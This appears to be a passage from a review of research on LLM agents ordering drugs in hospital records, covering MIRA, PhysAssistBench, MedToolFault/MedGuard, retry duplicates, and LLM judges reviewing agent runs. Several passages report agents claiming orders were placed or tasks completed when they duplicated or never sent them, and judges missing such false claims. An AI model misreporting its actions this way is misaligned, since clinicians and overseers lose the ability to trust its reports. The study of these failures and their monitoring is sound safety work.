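One patient's prescriptions, printed in the paper's supplement with the drug names removed, include a more serious inconsistency. The written instruction for one drug is 6 mg daily, 4 mg in the evening and 4 mg at bedtime, a total of 14 mg a day, but the structured fields list 6 mg once a day. A schema check would pass this entry, and a pharmacy system that reads only the structured fields would supply less than half the instructed amount.

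#### What physicians did on the same cases

Ten physicians worked through 311 of the cases with the same simulated patients and equivalent functions. Four were board-certified, with 7 to 11 years of experience. The others were four residents and two specialists.

| Measure | MIRA | Board-certified physicians | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home drugs entered | 95.2% | 12.5% | 18.1% |
| Home drugs entered, giving no credit for "continue home medications" | 95.2% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
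| Home-drug entries that were on the patient's list | 99.6% | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| Duplicate treatment, as a share of all drugs entered | 4.6% | 6.8% | 0.7% |

The first two rows measure thoroughness in data entry more than skill in prescribing. MIRA's instructions required it to list every drug with all its details and prohibited general phrases such as "request all pre-existing medication". The physicians were supposed to enter the drugs too, but many left the list for the ward, as they would in a busy emergency department. Kather and colleagues say the result should not be read as proof that AI is clinically superior at this task.

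The 99.6% in the third row means that MIRA rarely invented a home drug. When MIRA ordered a drug that was not on the home list, a physician judged whether it was a suitable treatment for the acute illness or its symptoms, and the calculation excluded it if it was. The figure therefore does not measure how often MIRA chose the right new treatment.

The instructions may also have helped MIRA avoid output gaps. A separate planning function wrote out each proposed drug field by field. MIRA had to call the order function with all of those values, then run the planning function again before closing the case. MIRA entered 95.2% of home drugs, so at most about 5% could have been lost between the conversation and the record, whatever the reason. Copying a list is easier than deciding on a new treatment, so this result is not directly comparable with PhysicianBench, but it suggests that instructions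 and software can get even an old model to enter nearly everything it has been told to enter.

#### Errors in the orders

Kather and colleagues report no clear medication errors among the treatments that MIRA started for symptoms and other acute problems. A reviewer later judged antibiotics unnecessary in four patients with pulmonary embolism, but defensible given the information available to MIRA at the time. The separate safety review found three cases of duplicate or overlapping treatment.

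- MIRA ordered ondansetron, a drug for nausea, twice for the same patient.
- For a patient with pulmonary embolism, it started two blood thinners, warfarin and enoxaparin. This is standard treatment at first, because warfarin takes several days to work, but MIRA did not write that enoxaparin should stop after five to seven days.
- A patient with diabetes had a potassium level of 7.0 mEq/L, which is dangerously high. MIRA recorded the patient's two usual insulins and added a single intravenous dose of 10 units with glucose, which moves potassium from the blood into the cells. The reviewer considered the treatment reasonable but wanted clearer instructions.

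In the last two cases, each order is defensible on its own but the combination is dangerous, so a check that examines one order at a time would miss both problems. A nurse who sees three insulin entries has to know that one is an emergency treatment for high potassium and the others are for blood sugar. If the single dose were repeated with the regular insulin, the patient's blood sugar could fall to a dangerous level. A blood thinner with no stop date could continue for weeks unless someone on the ward notices.

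#### The referees' objections

*Nature* also published the referees' reports and the replies to them in a *Peer Review File*. The file's title and corresponding author match the paper's, but it calls the agent AIDOC. The team renamed it MIRA after a referee pointed out that a radiology company was already using the original name. The citation given by TU Dresden (2026) has the same title and lists Dyke Ferber as first author and Jakob Kather as last.

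One referee objected that the scoring inflated the agent's results by crediting "equivalent" codes. The objection concerned procedures such as gallbladder removal, not drugs. The team replied that a surgeon had checked the language model's matching decisions and agreed with all of them. They also added measures that penalise unnecessary procedures. The final supplement lists exact and equivalent matches separately. For gallbladder inflammation, MIRA had 21 exact and 18 equivalent matches among 49 procedures, and the board-certified physicians had 8 exact and 21 equivalent matches.

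The more important objection for medication orders was that none of the main scores covered drug interactions or doses for patients with weak kidneys, which was true of the first version. The team then had a board-certified physician with access to the patients' full data review more than 450 drugs for severe interactions, kidney dosing, allergies, duplicate treatment and risky opioid prescribing. The team reported that MIRA's prescribing was safe within the scope of these checks. A second referee still thought there were too few cases, but withdrew the objection after the team extended the review to all the patients.

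The same exchange led to fairer scoring of physicians. The first version counted "continue home medications" as ordering no drugs, which gave the agent 94.6% and the physicians 5.1%. The published version gives physicians credit for the phrase, but the gap remains large.

The published paper answers both objections, but its answer on safety depends heavily on one physician's judgement of simulated orders. The referees also had the team acknowledge that GPT-4o may have seen the Boston data in training, since researchers can obtain the dataset. If so, MIRA's results could be better than they would be for new patients.

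### Orders requested in shorthand

Clinicians rarely write requests as complete as the tasks in PhysicianBench. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, June 2026) introduced PhysAssistBench, in which a doctor makes four connected requests about one patient and leaves out more as the conversation goes on. The benchmark has 324 sessions, in English and Chinese. The agent has 18 functions. Nine read the record, three simulate writing to it, five question the patient and one marks the end of the search for information.

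A language model grades each answer against a list of criteria. In English, the 14 models averaged 76.1 out of 100 on requests to write to the record, compared with 82.6 on simple lookups, 54.9 on clinical reasoning and 47.5 on collecting data from several sources. Few sessions went well from start to finish. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, scoring at least 60 on all four requests in 23.5% of the English sessions and at least 75 on all four in 8.0%.

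The models did much worse on write requests when the doctor left out the verb, averaging 55.6, compared with 87.2 when the doctor kept the verb but referred to something mentioned earlier, such as "the medication I just mentioned". Du and colleagues explain that without a verb, an instruction to write is hard to distinguish from a request to check. If a doctor has just asked about one drug and then types "and potassium, 40 by mouth", the doctor might want the agent to order potassium or to check whether the patient is already taking it.

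The missing verb may not account for the whole difference. When Du and colleagues gave eight models fully worded versions of the same requests, scores on those that had lacked a verb rose by only 2.2 points on average. That figure covers all kinds of request, so the effect on write requests could be larger. The write requests without verbs may also have been harder for other reasons.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in Chinese than in English. In 23% of the cases it passed only in Chinese, it had made too few function calls in English. Du and colleagues suspect that English training data has taught models to say they have no access to clinical records. Such a model could decline to place an order even when it has the function to create one.

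Another weakness of the scores for write requests is that Du and colleagues do not grade the calls directly. They reason that a model could not report the right values without having made the right searches. This holds for reading, since a model is unlikely to guess a potassium of 2.8, but a model can say it has added a drug to the list without making any call. The judge receives the model's answer, the correct data from the record and the criteria, and Du and colleagues do not mention giving it the calls. An agent that described the right order but never placed it could therefore score well, whereas PhysicianBench's grading program would search the server and find no order.

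## MedToolFault: orders repeated or lost after a failed response

Suppose an agent sends the order for 70 mEq of potassium, and the application returns a timeout error after waiting for a reply. The error doesn't show whether the server saved the order. If the request never arrived, the patient has no order, and the low potassium goes untreated unless the agent tries again. If the server saved the order and only the reply was lost, a second request creates a second order, and the patient could get 140 mEq. The request may also still be in a queue, in which case the order could appear a minute after the agent checked and found nothing.

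The error message is the same in all three cases. The table shows how many orders the patient ends up with.

| What happened to the first request | Agent stops | Agent sends a new request | Agent resends with the same request identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost before the server saved it | None | One | One |
| Saved, but the reply was lost | One | Two | One |
| Delayed, and saved later | One | Two | One |

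### Idempotency and request identifiers

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as doing it once, as with reading a blood test result. A POST request that creates an order is not idempotent, because the server normally creates a new order for each request.

The standard engineering remedy is a request identifier, or idempotency key. The sender attaches a unique code to the request and reuses it if it has to resend the request. The server stores the codes it has received, so it can recognise a repeat and return the first reply instead of creating another entry.

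Health Gorilla's *Idempotent Requests*, the documentation for a health-data service, describes a server that uses identifiers to detect repeated requests. If a request arrives with a known identifier and the same contents as the first, the server returns the original response. If the contents differ, it refuses the request. If it is still processing the first request, it returns a code indicating that.

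FHIR's nearest equivalent is the conditional create. Oracle's *Conditional Create* explains that the sender attaches a search to the new entry, and the server creates the entry only if the search finds no match. HL7 decided to warn in the standard that conditional operations are complex and that it does not expect every server to support them.

The search also has to identify one specific order. A search for any potassium order for this patient would block a second dose that the patient needs. In *Request Idempotency* (2020), a discussion among FHIR developers, one developer objected that the sender can't search for the entry's ID because it doesn't know the ID when it sends the request. An application can avoid this problem by writing its own identifier into the order and searching for that.

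Having the application manage the identifier is safer than leaving it to the model. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) showed three GPT-5.6 models a software request that had timed out, with its valid key and sometimes a second, invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 trials when the prompt labelled the invalid key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "candidate recovery key". In 11 of the remaining 30 trials, it retried with the invalid key, which creates a duplicate if the first request went through. The other two models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time.

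### Six kinds of tool failure

In November 2026, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, tested what clinical agents do when responses fail. They took the tasks from MedAgentBench but sent the agents' orders to a working FHIR server, so a repeated request really did create a second entry. Their 255 test tasks include 60 that require a change to the record. They introduced six kinds of failure:

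- The server rejects a search term that the agent would normally use, although its documentation lists one that works.
- The server is temporarily unavailable.
- The response contains an out-of-date result.
- The response contains another patient's data.
- A preliminary result conflicts with the final one.
- A request to write to the record times out, in some runs after the server has saved the entry and in others before.

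A run succeeds only if the answer is right, the record contains every required change, and the agent has made no forbidden change, such as a duplicate or an entry for the wrong patient. In the main experiment, Zhan and colleagues tested eight small open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They ran one of them, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode on and off, for a total of nine configurations. Counting only the tasks that each configuration had solved without a fault, the configurations failed 32.2–67.8% of the runs with a fault. Some follow-up experiments also included a larger open model, GPT-OSS-20B.

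A simple retry rule can create many duplicates when the server saves an entry and then returns a timeout. In 60 runs with this fault, Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, made 51 duplicates under an ordinary retry policy and five with no added policy. It made none with MedGuard, the checking software that Zhan and colleagues built.

Few of these duplicates can have been drug orders. Zhan and colleagues count 67 of the 300 tasks as requiring a write. Recording a blood pressure and making an orthopaedic referral always require one, and each accounts for 30 tasks, leaving at most seven for magnesium, potassium and the HbA1c test together. At least 53 of the 60 timeouts therefore involved a blood pressure or a referral. A server would duplicate a potassium order in the same way, but the experiment provides little direct evidence about medication.

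The same arithmetic supports Ghafouri's finding that only three of the original tasks need a medication order. It is hard to reconcile with the 44 counted in the audit by Mantravadi and colleagues.

### How MedGuard decides whether to resend

MedGuard sits between the agent and the record. When the agent writes an order, it works as follows.

1. It searches the patient's record for equivalent orders and notes which ones already exist.
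2. It sends the new order.
3. If the response leaves the outcome unclear, it repeats the search and compares the two lists.
4. If exactly one equivalent order has appeared, it treats the order as saved. If none has, it sends the order once more. If several have appeared, or the search fails, it leaves the outcome unresolved.

The first search matters if the patient already had an order for 70 mEq from the day before. Without that search, the software could mistake yesterday's order for today's and never resend the missing one.

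MedGuard also checks data that the agent reads. Each blood test in FHIR contains a reference to a patient, and MedGuard compares this with the patient the agent asked about. If they differ, it fetches the requested patient's results again. It also checks the test code and discards preliminary results. These checks don't catch the error when the agent requests the wrong patient's data, because the data then match the request.

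For two models, telling the agent to make these checks worked less well than having software make them. Zhan and colleagues gave some agents a checklist covering the patient's identity, the evidence and the outcome of each write. In runs with faults, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 51.2% of the time with the checklist and 71.8% with MedGuard. GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 69.4% of the time with the checklist and 92.2% with MedGuard. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear benefit from MedGuard over the checklist.

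### More completed tasks, and sometimes more unsafe ones

MedGuard raised the success rate of all nine configurations by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points on tasks they could solve without faults. But for some models it also increased the number of runs with a forbidden change to the record. The table gives results for five models. The last two columns count unsafe runs among the 202 in which a fault occurred on a task that required a write.

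| Model | Success, no faults | Success, faults | Success, faults and MedGuard | Unsafe runs, no MedGuard | Unsafe runs, MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 51.2% | 75.9% | 36 | 13 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.2% | 47.5% | 75.6% | 73 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.2% | 37.5% | 46.0% | 67 | 5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 23.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 22 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 125 | 174 |

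Unsafe runs may have increased for Phi and Llama because MedGuard repaired searches that would otherwise have stalled the run. A weak model then gets far enough to write something, often incorrectly. But low competence can't be the whole explanation, because unsafe runs also increased for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, which solved 87.8% of tasks without faults. Even without MedGuard, Phi and Llama made no duplicates after a saved write, yet they failed most tasks, so having no duplicates isn't evidence that an agent places orders reliably.

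On a further set of tasks that used records from another hospital dataset, Qwen3.5-9B's unsafe runs fell from 12 to none with MedGuard, but its successes with faults also fell, from 481 of 732 to 297. Zhan and colleagues traced many of the lost runs to MedGuard's error messages. When a search contained a mistake, MedGuard replaced the server's detailed explanation with a general notice that verification had failed, so the agent repeated the faulty search and never wrote the entry. On the same tasks, GPT-OSS-20B's successes rose from 519 to 726.

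#### Delayed orders and other people's orders

MedGuard's comparison works only if a saved order is visible immediately and nobody else is writing to the same record. Zhan and colleagues deliberately broke each condition. When a saved order stayed hidden from the next search, all four models they tested failed all 60 runs, because in step 4 MedGuard sends another order if the search finds no new one.

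When a second program wrote an equivalent entry at about the same time, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 60 of 120 runs with MedGuard and 3 without it. This could happen on a ward if a doctor saw no potassium order and entered one by hand while the agent's request was still pending. If the server saved both orders, MedGuard would find two new ones and could not determine which was the agent's. If the server saved only the doctor's order, the patient would get the right treatment, but the agent would report an order it had not placed.

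Request identifiers would handle the delayed entry if the server supported them. They would not prevent the doctor's duplicate, because the doctor's order would have a different identifier. The hospital would still depend on the EHR's duplicate alert and the pharmacist to catch that duplicate.

### Stronger models and delayed writes

Zhan and colleagues tested no frontier models, so it is unknown how well such models would do on MedToolFault. The best evidence comes from business software. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on tasks such as charging customers, sending email and opening support tickets. Li instructed the models to perform each action exactly once.

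When the server had completed the action and only the reply was missing, the six frontier models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. They usually checked the record before trying again. When the first request was still in progress, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs because the check found nothing. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, at 25%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 68%. When the network delivered one request twice, the frontier models received no error to warn them, and the duplication rate was 74%.

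Li also proves that checking the record can't solve the problem of delayed requests. An agent that always completes the task when the first request is lost must resend the request at some point. If the first request is instead delayed past that point, the agent has seen the same responses, so it still resends the request and creates a duplicate.

Waiting before checking helps if the hospital knows the longest possible delay. Li tested delays from 40 seconds to two hours. Software that waited up to an hour before checking got 84% of runs right and took an average of 50 simulated minutes per run. When software attached a request identifier to every write, 94% of runs were right after 1.5 minutes. A patient can often wait an hour for potassium tablets, but not for an emergency drug.

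Offering identifiers on every write, with no other change, reduced duplicates from 28% to 4% of runs across four models. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents left the identifier off the first request or changed it for the second. No duplicates occurred in the 432 cases where an agent repeated a delayed request with its original identifier.

Automatic retries, which many programming libraries perform by default, reduced the share of runs with every action done exactly once from 72% to 50%. *UndoBench* (2026) also found that simple retries after an unclear failure led to duplicates, in 65.6% of trials for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51.3% for GLM-5.2. A hospital that connects an agent to its EHR should therefore check whether any layer of the software resends orders without notifying the agent.

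A checking layer can also make a strong model less careful. Li tested a layer that told the agent the layer would check the record before repeating any order, but this check missed the same errors as the agent's own. With the layer in place, GPT-6 Sol asked a human operator for help in 3% of runs with a delayed request, down from 12%, and its rate of duplicate orders rose from 50% to 71%.

In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so clinicians would often have no warning. Nobody has published comparable figures for frontier models placing drug orders, or for how often hospital servers save an order late. Without knowing how often late saves happen, a hospital can't convert these rates into an expected number of duplicate orders.

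### Records that disagree about the patient

MedGuard compares patient references because agents often fail to compare them. Zhan and colleagues cite a 2026 journal article by Klang and colleagues, *Clinical agents fail silently on patient identity*, which appears to be the published version of the preprint *Clinical Agents Don’t Care*. The preprint describes agents that copied diagnosis codes from emergency visits into patients' records. Each agent received a batch of ten visits for one patient. In some batches, one visit had another patient's header, a record number with one digit changed, or a different age. An agent could write "UNKNOWN" if it was unsure.

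The six models made 1.2 million function calls in total. GPT-4.1 marked the visit that had another patient's header as unknown in 17.4% of runs and never detected the smaller changes. GPT-4.1-nano detected 4.4% of the swapped headers and fewer than 1% of the changed record numbers or ages. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, although it left out responses in 12.6% of cases.

These models are old, and copying codes is a narrower task than ordering a drug. An agent told to copy may ignore a different age because checking it isn't part of the task. Still, a hospital can't assume that an agent will notice when a potassium result belongs to someone else. *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology*, a systematic review, recommends fixed software checks on patient identifiers before an agent acts. Such a check is simple to write because it only has to compare two record numbers.

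Newer models also pass on details without checking them against the function's response. In July 2026, *PatientAgentBench* reported that some agents based on Claude models told patients their appointment was on July 2 when the booking function had returned July 3.

### Different orders from the same request

An agent can also produce different orders from run to run without any software fault. In the repeated runs by Bellibatlu and colleagues (September 2026), Llama-3.1-8B's orders varied in every task where it placed any. In one task it recorded the same blood pressure in three ways: "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure, 118 under the code for diastolic pressure, and 77 under the diastolic code. Only the third is a correct diastolic reading, and it omits the systolic pressure. In a magnesium task, one run ordered a gram of the drug and another recorded an observation, so the patient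 in the second run would have received no magnesium.

In the tasks where Llama placed an order on some runs but not others, 61 of the 72 runs without an order ended with the agent declaring itself finished. Some of these runs may have been correct, since several tasks require an order only if a blood test result is low or out of date. But when the agent never attempts a required order, there is no timeout or error, so a layer like MedGuard has no write to check.

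Reducing the randomness of the model's output made its orders more consistent. At a low setting, two runs of the same task gave different orders 33% of the time for Llama and 8% for Qwen3-4B, compared with 78% and 29% at the higher setting. These averages cover only tasks in which the model placed at least one order. In a separate test with randomness turned off, the output was identical across runs when the computer handled one request at a time. When it handled several at once, as it would in a hospital, the wording varied in four of 12 combinations of model, prompt and settings, but the orders did not change.

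Both models are small, and stronger ones may be more consistent. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on clinical questions that only required reading records, and the model's overall score had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points. But individual answers can change between runs even when the overall score barely does, and GPT-5.5's inconsistency across repeated attempts at PhysicianBench suggests that results on longer tasks still vary.

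Retries are riskier if the model writes the order again from scratch, because the new order may differ from the first. After an order for 70 mEq times out, the model might write 40 mEq the second time. If the server had saved the first order, a search for an identical order would not find it, and the patient could get 110 mEq. The application should keep a copy of the original request and resend it with the same identifier.

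## Injected errors: what automatic reviewers catch

A request identifier can stop an application from placing the same order twice, but it can't catch an order that was wrong the first time. A hospital can add an automatic reviewer to catch those errors. One kind is a rule-based checker, ordinary code that tests the agent's run against fixed rules. Unlike a schema or a dose limit, it can check the whole run as well as a single call. Another kind is an LLM judge, a second language model that assesses whether the run was correct and safe.

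Measuring how many errors a reviewer catches requires knowing where the errors are. Real runs don't include that information, so in November 2026 Ghafouri inserted errors deliberately.

### One error in each run

The two open-weight agents in Ghafouri's study each attempted the 300 MedAgentBench tasks and the 15 added potassium and magnesium tasks twice, for 1,260 runs. Ghafouri kept 137 runs that passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker, then added 56 scripted runs to make 193 correct runs.

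A program copied these runs and put one error into each copy, producing 416 faulty runs. For example, it might change the dose in a correct potassium run from 70 mEq to 700 mEq. If the agent's final answer mentioned the dose, the program changed it there too, so the answer still matched the order. If the error changed a search, for example by using another patient's record number, the program ran the altered search on the server to get a real response.

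Six open-weight judges then reviewed the correct and faulty runs separately. They were Qwen3 8B and 32B, gpt-oss 20B and 120B, Gemma 3 27B, and MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma 3 with extra medical training. The judges also reviewed 60 copies with a harmless edit, such as reordered fields, which made little difference to their verdicts.

### Why detection rates mislead

A judge that flags every run catches every error, but its flags don't help separate faulty runs from correct ones. In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B reviewed runs of a simulated customer-support agent in August 2026. It flagged 99% of the faulty runs and 100% of the correct ones.

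Ghafouri therefore adopted a measure from Mohammadi's study, paired discrimination, which compares each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

```
paired discrimination =
    (pairs with only the faulty run flagged
     − pairs with only the correct run flagged)
    / all pairs
```

Suppose a judge reviews 100 pairs. It flags both runs in 50 pairs, only the faulty run in 35, only the correct run in 5, and neither in 10. It caught 85% of the errors, but its paired discrimination is (35 − 5) / 100 = 0.30. A score of 1 means it flagged every faulty run and no correct ones. A score of 0 means it flagged faulty and correct runs equally often.

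Some studies of prescription review report only the share of problems found. In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, Huang, Sun and Liu (2026) gave five chatbots 100 prescriptions with 270 known problems, taken from a Chinese pharmacists' competition. In April 2026, the chatbots found between 45% (GPT-4o mini) and 70% (Kimi K2) of the problems. The score ignored false alarms, so a chatbot that objected to everything would have scored well, and the study doesn't show what share of the chatbots' warnings were correct.

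### What the judge needs to see

Ghafouri varied how much of the run the judges could read. The table gives averages for the six judges when they were told to check each step.

| What the judge sees | Discrimination, error leaves the final answer unchanged | Discrimination, error changes the answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus the agent's calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
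| The same, plus the record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

About three-quarters of the errors left the final answer unchanged. In those cases, a judge that was given only the task and the answer received the same text for the faulty and correct runs, so it couldn't tell them apart. These judges still flagged more than half of the correct runs, and 56% when asked for an overall verdict instead of a step-by-step check. They did no better when the error changed the answer. If an agent reports a potassium of 3.8, a judge without the blood test can't detect that the laboratory reported 2.8.

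The record's responses made the largest difference, raising overall discrimination by 0.39 compared with calls alone. Discrimination was 0.75 with everything visible, and the published figures imply that it would be slightly higher, about 0.78, without the agent's reasoning. For misreported values, adding the reasoning reduced discrimination by 0.18, perhaps because the reasoning sometimes repeated the wrong value in an otherwise sensible argument. A hospital that uses a judge should therefore send it the calls and the raw responses, and test whether adding the agent's reasoning makes its judgments worse.

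Changing the judges' instructions altered discrimination by at most 0.10 when the evidence stayed the same. The wording mattered more in one of Mohammadi's experiments, where a 14-billion-parameter model saw every step. On errors that left the reply unchanged, the model scored 1.00 when told to check each step and 0.69 when told to judge only the reply.

### Which errors each reviewer caught

The next table compares the benchmark's own grader, Ghafouri's rule-based checker and the judges, who saw the full run. The last column counts an error as caught if a majority of the six judges flagged the run.

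| Error | Faulty runs | Grader | Rule-based checker | Average judge | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit, such as mg for mEq | 60 | 100% | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Order, or lack of one, that contradicts the blood test | 60 | 100% | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Required blood test never read | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
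| Value misreported in the reasoning or answer | 60 | 100% | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| Order reported as placed but never sent | 60 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong clinical code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 91% | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The grader did best overall, but it was given the correct answers. Real patients' orders don't come with an answer key, so a hospital would have to rely on the other two kinds of reviewer.

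The rule-based checker caught every error of five types, including all the tenfold doses and skipped blood tests. It caught no wrong codes, apparently because none of its rules compared codes. A check against the hospital's formulary would catch many wrong codes and units, so code could do better than the 71% this set of rules caught. The checker's perfect record on doses depends on the tasks' explicit dosing rules.

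The judges, by contrast, caught nearly all the wrong codes and units. This may be partly because the tasks supply the correct codes. A judge given an ordinary request and no access to the drug list might miss far more of these errors.

#### Misreported values

The judges had the most trouble when the agent misreported a value from the record. A majority of them flagged only 35% of these runs. Ghafouri read 40 of the verdicts that wrongly called a run safe. In nine, the judge's explanation mentioned that the value contradicted the record, but the judge did not treat this as a reason to flag the run. These judges may have considered the error harmless if the order itself was right. But a clinician who is wrongly told that the patient's potassium is 3.8 may cancel a correct order for 70 mEq.

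Mohammadi's 14-billion-parameter judge had a similar weakness. It flagged every error that left the reply unchanged, but usually missed a false claim added to the end of the reply, such as that the agent had cancelled a subscription. Of the four false sentences tested, the judge caught one all eight times and the other three only once in 42 runs. In both studies, judges could follow the steps of a run closely and still accept a false statement about it. Code can compare such statements with the run, at least where they involve numbers.

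#### Tenfold overdoses

MedGemma missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none. If an agent ordered 700 mEq of potassium instead of 70 and the dose limit failed, MedGemma might classify the order as safe. Its overall discrimination was 0.73, compared with 0.81 for Gemma 3, the general model of the same size. Comparing one pair of models can't show that medical training makes judges worse, but such training isn't a good reason for a hospital to choose a judge.

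Ghafouri also assigned each error one of four levels of potential harm, using rules based on the NCC MERP scale. No clinician reviewed these levels. Only 12 errors were at the highest level, and nine were the tenfold overdoses, which most judges caught easily. The judges' better record on the most severe errors therefore mostly reflects these overdoses, and gives little indication of whether the judges would catch other kinds of dangerous order.

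### Why most warnings can be false

Faulty runs outnumbered correct ones by more than two to one in this test. In a hospital, most orders would be correct, so even a low false-alarm rate would produce many false warnings.

Gemma 3, which tied with Qwen3 32B for the best discrimination, caught 85% of the errors. It wrongly flagged five of the 193 correct runs, a false-alarm rate of about 2.6%, which Ghafouri rounds to 3%. Suppose it reviews 10,000 orders, 1% of them faulty.

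1. There are 100 faulty orders, and the judge flags 85 of them.
2. There are 9,900 correct orders, and the judge flags 2.6% of them, or about 257.
3. The judge has issued 342 warnings, of which 85 are real: 85 / 342 = 25%.

A pharmacist who investigated every warning would find that three out of four were false, and 15 faulty orders would get no warning. These figures depend heavily on how many orders are faulty.

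| Faulty orders | Real warnings per 10,000 orders | False warnings per 10,000 orders | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 260 | 3% |
| 1% | 85 | 257 | 25% |
| 5% | 425 | 247 | 63% |

The same judge's warnings therefore become less reliable as an agent improves. Ghafouri assumed the 1% and 5% rates, and agents tested so far have often failed far more than 5% of tasks. But a hospital would presumably not let an agent place orders until its error rate was low, and most of the judge's warnings would then be false.

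The judge that catches the most errors may be the wrong choice if it also flags many correct runs. Gpt-oss 120B caught 96% of the errors, more than any other judge, but flagged 14% of correct runs. If 1% of orders were faulty, only about 6% of its warnings would be correct. Gpt-oss 20B flagged about 1% of correct runs, so between 40% and 60% of its warnings would be correct, but it would miss 29% of the faulty orders.

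These estimates are rough because the number of correct runs is small. Five false alarms in 193 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 6%. At 1%, 46% of Gemma 3's warnings would be real, and at 6%, only 13% would be. Mohammadi's best judge flagged none of 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of its warnings would be real.

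#### The same arithmetic with real prescriptions

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, tested Qwen3-14B as a reviewer of 213 outpatient prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital, giving it the relevant sections of each drug's package insert. The model flagged all 62 prescriptions that experts considered inappropriate and 15 of the 151 they considered appropriate, so the experts agreed with about 80% of its warnings.

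That figure depends on 29% of the prescriptions in the sample being inappropriate. Liu and colleagues calculate that it would fall to 53% if 10% were inappropriate, and to 35% if 5% were. At 1%, it would be about 9%.

Some of the false alarms may have been real problems. When the experts rechecked prescriptions they had called appropriate but a reviewer in the study had flagged, they changed their minds about three. The test also left out some of the hardest errors, because the sample contained no clinically significant drug interactions and the model could not see allergies or kidney function. Most of the inappropriate prescriptions were for a drug that did not fit the diagnosis. Clinicians wrote all of these prescriptions, and an agent's mistakes might differ from theirs.

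### Adding judges and adding rules

In Ghafouri's test, a majority of the judges flagged 87% of the faulty runs. If six judges each caught 84% of errors and their misses were independent, at least four of them would flag about 94%. The group's discrimination was about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best single judge.

The judges often made the same errors. Most judges caught wrong codes and most missed misreported values, so a second judge usually agreed with the first. Voting made the result worse for misreported values, where the average judge caught 49% and the majority only 35%. This happened because when most judges missed an error, the vote overruled those that caught it.

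*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this overlap on questions about how one sentence relates to another. A panel of nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent judges. Weighting the votes differently could not fix this, because the votes did not contain the missing information.

Asking the same model several times helps even less. Mohammadi took a majority vote over three answers from one judge, which tripled the cost without a measurable gain. The vote missed 42 false promises, and the judge had not flagged 32 of them in any of its three answers.

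#### A checker and judges together

Adding the rule-based checker helped more than adding judges, because the checker missed different errors than the judges did. Ghafouri counted an error as caught if either the checker or a majority of the judges flagged the run, and together they caught 97% of the errors. Every error the checker missed was a wrong code, a wrong unit or a misreported value. The majority caught every wrong code and wrong unit, so the dozen or so errors that neither caught must all have been misreported values.

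A combination like this also adds together the false alarms from each check. The majority's detection rate and discrimination suggest that it flagged about 2% of correct runs. The test didn't measure how many the checker would flag, because Ghafouri kept only runs that had passed the checker. If 1% of orders were faulty and the checker never raised a false alarm, about a third of the combined warnings would be real. If the checker wrongly flagged another 5% of correct orders, the share would fall to about an eighth.

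A rule can look better on scripted runs than on real ones. Mohammadi wrote an extra rule requiring the support agent to make its calls in a set order. It caught all 50 errors of the type it targeted and flagged none of the 100 correct scripted runs. But when a language model did the same work, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that all the other rules had passed. Some of the 27 may have contained errors, but an agent can also do a task correctly without following the script's order.

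#### Rules that block calls

Rules enforced in code can also stop a bad call before it reaches the record. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) had language models draft a safety policy for MedAgentBench, then wrote code to enforce 23 of its rules. Without the code, GPT-5 broke at least one of these rules in 23% of runs when it had a separate function for each kind of request, and in 39% when it wrote the web requests itself. With the code, it broke none, because the code blocked any call that would have broken a rule.

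GPT-5 completed 67% of tasks with the rules, compared with 59% and 64% in the two versions without them. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped, because a refused agent learned what was wrong and could try again. They left out ten requirements that needed medical expertise, such as the right dosage unit for each drug, so the result provides little evidence about wrong doses. It does show that a hospital can enforce procedural rules without making the agent less useful.

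Rules can also block nearly every run that tries to write to the record. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a language model to turn the same policy into a larger set of rules, then applied them to recordings of Hong and colleagues' runs. Among the ordinary runs that had already passed through the hand-written rules, 86 tried to write to the record, and the new rules would have blocked 85.

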